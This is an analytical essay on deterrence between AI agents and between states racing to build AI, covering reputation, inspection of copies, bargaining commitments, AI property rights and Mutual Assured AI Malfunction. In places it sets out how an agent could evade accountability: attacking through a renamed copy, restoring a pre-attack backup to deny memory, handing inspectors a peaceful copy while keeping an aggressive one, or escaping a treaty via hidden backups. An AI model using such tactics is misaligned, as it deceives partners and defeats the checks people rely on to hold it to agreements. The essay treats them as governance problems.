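Two agents that trade with each other have a reason to keep the peace that doesn't depend on fear of war. Suppose an agent could gain g by attacking a partner once, after which the partner would never deal with it again. Peaceful trade is worth b a month more than the agent could get elsewhere, and after each month there is a probability δ that the relationship continues for another. The expected value of all future trade is b(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), so the agent does better to keep the peace if

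bδ/(1 − δ) > g

If g is 10 and b is 1, δ must be above 91 per cent. The condition is much easier to meet if other partners hear about the attack and stop trading too, and harder to meet if the attacker might escape blame.

| Who stops trading after an attack | Chance that they identify the attacker | Monthly chance of continuing needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 100% | 91% |
| Ten partners, each worth 1 a month | 100% | 50% |
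| Ten partners, each worth 1 a month | 25% | 80% |

Backups help here because an agent that expects to survive has a longer future in which to trade, which raises δ. They also let a victim return and tell others who attacked it, if it saved the evidence in time.

But software can shed a bad reputation more easily than a country can. An agent could attack a rival through a new copy under another name, or restore itself from a version saved before the attack and truthfully say that it doesn't remember the attack. Partners would have to keep records on something harder to replace, such as the agent's owner. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that every AI agent have an identifier that ties it to a person or company, and that agents normally refuse to deal with those that lack one. Partners could also offer newcomers only small deals at first, so that an agent that changed its name would lose months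 of good business.

Reputation stops restraining agents when they know their dealings are about to end, as in Chupilkin's ten-round game. An agent that will soon be strong enough to do without partners is in a similar position, because its b is falling towards zero.

### Letting a rival inspect a copy

Clifton asks why intelligent agents would fight when both could do better by settling. One reason is that each has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to hide it. Another is that neither can commit to keeping a bargain. AGIs might be able to reduce both problems by making copies of themselves and letting their rivals examine the copies.

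Suppose agent A would win a fight over some computers 70 per cent of the time, but can't prove this without revealing a secret weapon. A and B could each put a copy of themselves in a sealed system, where the copies would inspect each other and send back only the odds. A and B could then hold a lottery that gives A a 70 per cent chance of getting the computers. This would be as good for both as fighting, and would destroy nothing. Inspection would also have to show that the loser will accept the result.

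This could reduce small conflicts in particular, because agents probe rivals partly to find out what they will do. It might also allow an agent to prove that it has a backup without revealing its location. A copy of the rival could examine the storage site from inside a sealed system and report only that the backup exists. The backup would then be a stronger deterrent to anyone who wants to destroy the agent.

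Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might fight anyway. AGIs could need time to make themselves easier to inspect, and an agent that took this time might fall behind its rivals. Early AGIs might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to examine one another. Some agents may be so complicated that others could predict their behavior only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. A partial improvement could also make things worse, because an agent whose threats are more believable has more reason to make them.

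It is also hard to know whether the copy is genuine, because an agent could hand over a peaceful version of itself and keep an aggressive one running elsewhere. *Law-Following AI 3* proposes that two parties agree to use only law-following AI agents and let a neutral third party, bound by confidentiality, inspect the agents and how their owners developed them. This would help because an inspector who has followed an agent's development is harder to fool than one who sees only a finished copy.

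If an agent has backups, a rival can't verify its commitment to a treaty by inspecting only the running copy. Suppose the agent modifies itself so that it can't break the treaty, and the rival confirms the change. If the agent has kept a copy from before the change, it or its owner can escape the treaty by restoring that copy. The rival therefore needs to inspect the backups too, and to know that it has seen all of them. But a backup becomes less secure as outsiders learn more about it, so an agent may have to choose between keeping its backups hidden and convincing rivals that it will keep the treaty.

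### Commitments that clash

Even perfectly believable promises can lead to a fight if they are incompatible. DiGiovanni models how this might happen in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems. In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually chooses a program, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. Before choosing, each can bind itself in part, for example by promising never to accept less than half. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob for 70, they can't both get what they want, and each does whatever its program prescribes for failure, which may be to attack.

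Alice could try to avoid this by finding out what Bob has committed to before she commits herself. But if Bob knows that she is watching, he has a reason to make a large demand first and leave her to adjust. Alice might therefore avoid learning what Bob has committed to until she has made her own commitment, to show him that he can't influence her. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since Bob might do the same.

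An example with invented numbers suggests that backups would make stubborn demands more attractive, and clashes more likely. Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and each can either commit to demanding 70 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both commit, they fight. If a fight leaves both with nothing, Alice gains by committing only if she thinks there is less than a 40 per cent chance that Bob will commit too. If backups leave each with something worth 15 after a fight, she gains by committing whenever she thinks that chance is below 57 per cent.

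Conditional commitments could prevent some of these clashes. Clifton suggests that an agent could commit to a demand but also to trying a second round of bargaining, under different rules, if the two sides' demands are incompatible. Another idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to do something harmless as seriously as a threat to do something terrible. A rival could then threaten the harmless thing, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat. Both ideas require the agents to plan for a clash before they make their demands, and the second also requires rivals to believe that the agent cares about the harmless thing.

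DiGiovanni leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. This probably makes conflict look more likely than it would be, since an agent with many partners has a reason to avoid being known as stubborn. DiGiovanni also assumes that every commitment is fully believable, which rules out fights that begin because one agent thinks the other is bluffing.

### Agreed limits and communication

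Rivals can also agree on what they won't attack and on how to contact each other in a crisis. In 1999, India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration and a memorandum in which they agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and report nuclear accidents, but neither document prevented the fighting at Kargil. The agreements gave the two governments no way to check what each other's troops were doing in the mountains, and people still argue about how much Pakistan's prime minister knew about the Kargil operation when he signed the declaration.

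An AI agent could be in a similar position. The copy that negotiates an agreement might not know what its owner or another copy is planning, so its sincerity would be little evidence that the agreement would be kept. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it complies with an agreement. Such a system might have helped at Lahore if it had covered the mountains as well as the missiles.

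Communication is still worthwhile, since messages reduced attacks in Chupilkin's game. But a hotline between agents might work better if they had to report accidents automatically, because Payne's models never voluntarily explained their accidents.

A ban on hunting for backups could make small attacks more common. It would be easy to state, and both agents would want it, but if they trusted it completely, each would know that a small attack couldn't lead to its own permanent destruction, and might attack more often. Snyder's paradox could then apply to the agreement itself. To discourage these attacks, the agents could also agree on compensation for them.

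### Rights to make contracts and own property

The threat of loss restrains an agent better if the agent owns something. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AGIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. They are writing about conflict between humans and AIs, but part of their argument also applies to conflict between AIs. Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner can delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein think a disobedient AGI would expect its owner to delete it anyway, so a further legal penalty would add little deterrence.

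In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if they both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace. Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade. In the example of a small trade, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if nothing changes hands, so a trade is worth 2 to each. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000, so on these figures a thousand future trades would be worth as much as the attack gains. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to make billions of agreements possible.

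For the prospect of future trade to restrain conflict, the agents have to trust each other. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack as well, since it gains nothing from future trade if it won't be there to take part. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other may be unenforceable, because after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody to sue. This problem is much smaller for two AI agents. A fight between them would normally leave the courts standing, and a victim with a backup could be restored and make a claim. The court could then award it the attacker's computers and money, which the attacker's own backup doesn't protect.

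Part of the case for rights is weaker between AIs, however. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to continue even if AIs become better than humans at everything, because the AIs would still gain by leaving their less valuable tasks to people. Two agents that run the same weights would be equally good at every task, so they would trade mainly when one owned something the other lacked. A court would also have to decide which copies count as the same owner, and Salib and Goldstein say they leave open how to tell one AI system from another.

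Hendrycks and colleagues oppose granting such rights for now. An AI can copy itself in seconds, while a child takes decades to grow up, so they fear that AIs with property and votes could soon outnumber people. They would rather keep each agent under a person or company that is responsible for it. A court could then fine the owner, but this would restrain the agent only if the owner controls it or the agent cares about the owner's losses. An agent with property could also be more dangerous, since it could buy weapons or more computers. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk, and suggest that the law should recognise an AI's rights only while it refrains from using its wealth to become better at harming people. This condition seems sensible, but a court would find it hard to enforce against an agent that had hidden most of its property.

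### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between states in the age of AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tries to use AI to gain overwhelming power, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that no state should try because each can expect this response.

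The sabotage could start with spying and then become more severe. A rival might bribe an employee to tamper with the training data, so that the finished model performs poorly for no obvious reason. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes on the data centre would come next, followed by threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like MAIM already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

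MAIM depends on the projects remaining vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Backups make the projects less vulnerable. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers could go back to the last good copy after an attack. The saboteur would have destroyed only the work done since that copy was saved.

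If each act of sabotage delays a project by two weeks and a rival manages one every eight weeks, the project still makes six weeks of progress in every eight, so a year's work takes sixteen months. To stop the project, the rival would have to attack every two weeks or cause four times the delay with each attack. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

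If sabotage only delays a project, it could easily become routine. According to MIRI, in two tabletop exercises about the race to build superintelligent AI, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in an exercise risk nothing. Still, the result fits Snyder's reasoning. Two nuclear powers that don't want an all-out war can hurt each other in a way the victim can recover from, so neither has a strong reason to stop.

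But routine sabotage might not remain enough. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a state could also rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect MAIM to slow AI progress rather than halt it, partly because better algorithms don't depend on any one data centre. They also warn that if security improves enough to stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks, a state that feels threatened would have only missiles left. Saved copies could have the same effect. A government might settle for delaying a rival's project by a few months at a time until the project was close to success, and then decide that delay was no longer enough.

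The critics also doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify a response. MIRI finds the plan circular because states need inspections to tell whether a rival has gone too far, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade the rival to accept those inspections. A state might also deter sabotage of its own project. Wildeford and Delaney think China would hesitate to launch a severe cyberattack on an American project if the United States might respond with nuclear weapons.

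*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that critics have taken the comparison with nuclear deterrence too literally. MAIM relies on stopping a dangerous project in advance, as the United States has tried to do in Iran, rather than on retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. A state therefore doesn't need a secure second strike for MAIM to work. MAIM also doesn't depend on the victim identifying the saboteur, because the prospect of sabotage makes the project less attractive even if the saboteur stays unknown.

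They also say that MAIM doesn't have to stop superintelligence for good, because a delay of some years would give states time to set up inspections. In response to the point about gradual progress, they say that a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help should provoke sabotage. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They think the exact limit can stay vague. Nobody knows precisely what kind of cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out.

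This is a good answer to the complaint that sabotage only causes delay, since delay is what they want. It is less convincing about routine conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja see early, mild sabotage as a way to warn a rival that it is going too far. But if both countries were already sabotaging each other every few weeks, neither could easily tell a serious warning from routine sabotage. Saved copies would make this worse, because the victim would barely notice a mild attack, and a state sending a warning would have to do more damage to get its attention.

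MAIM suggests a threat that might work between AI agents with backups. The sabotage targets a project's progress, and a backup can't restore lost time. An agent in a hurry might therefore leave others alone if each attack meant losing several weeks to retaliation.
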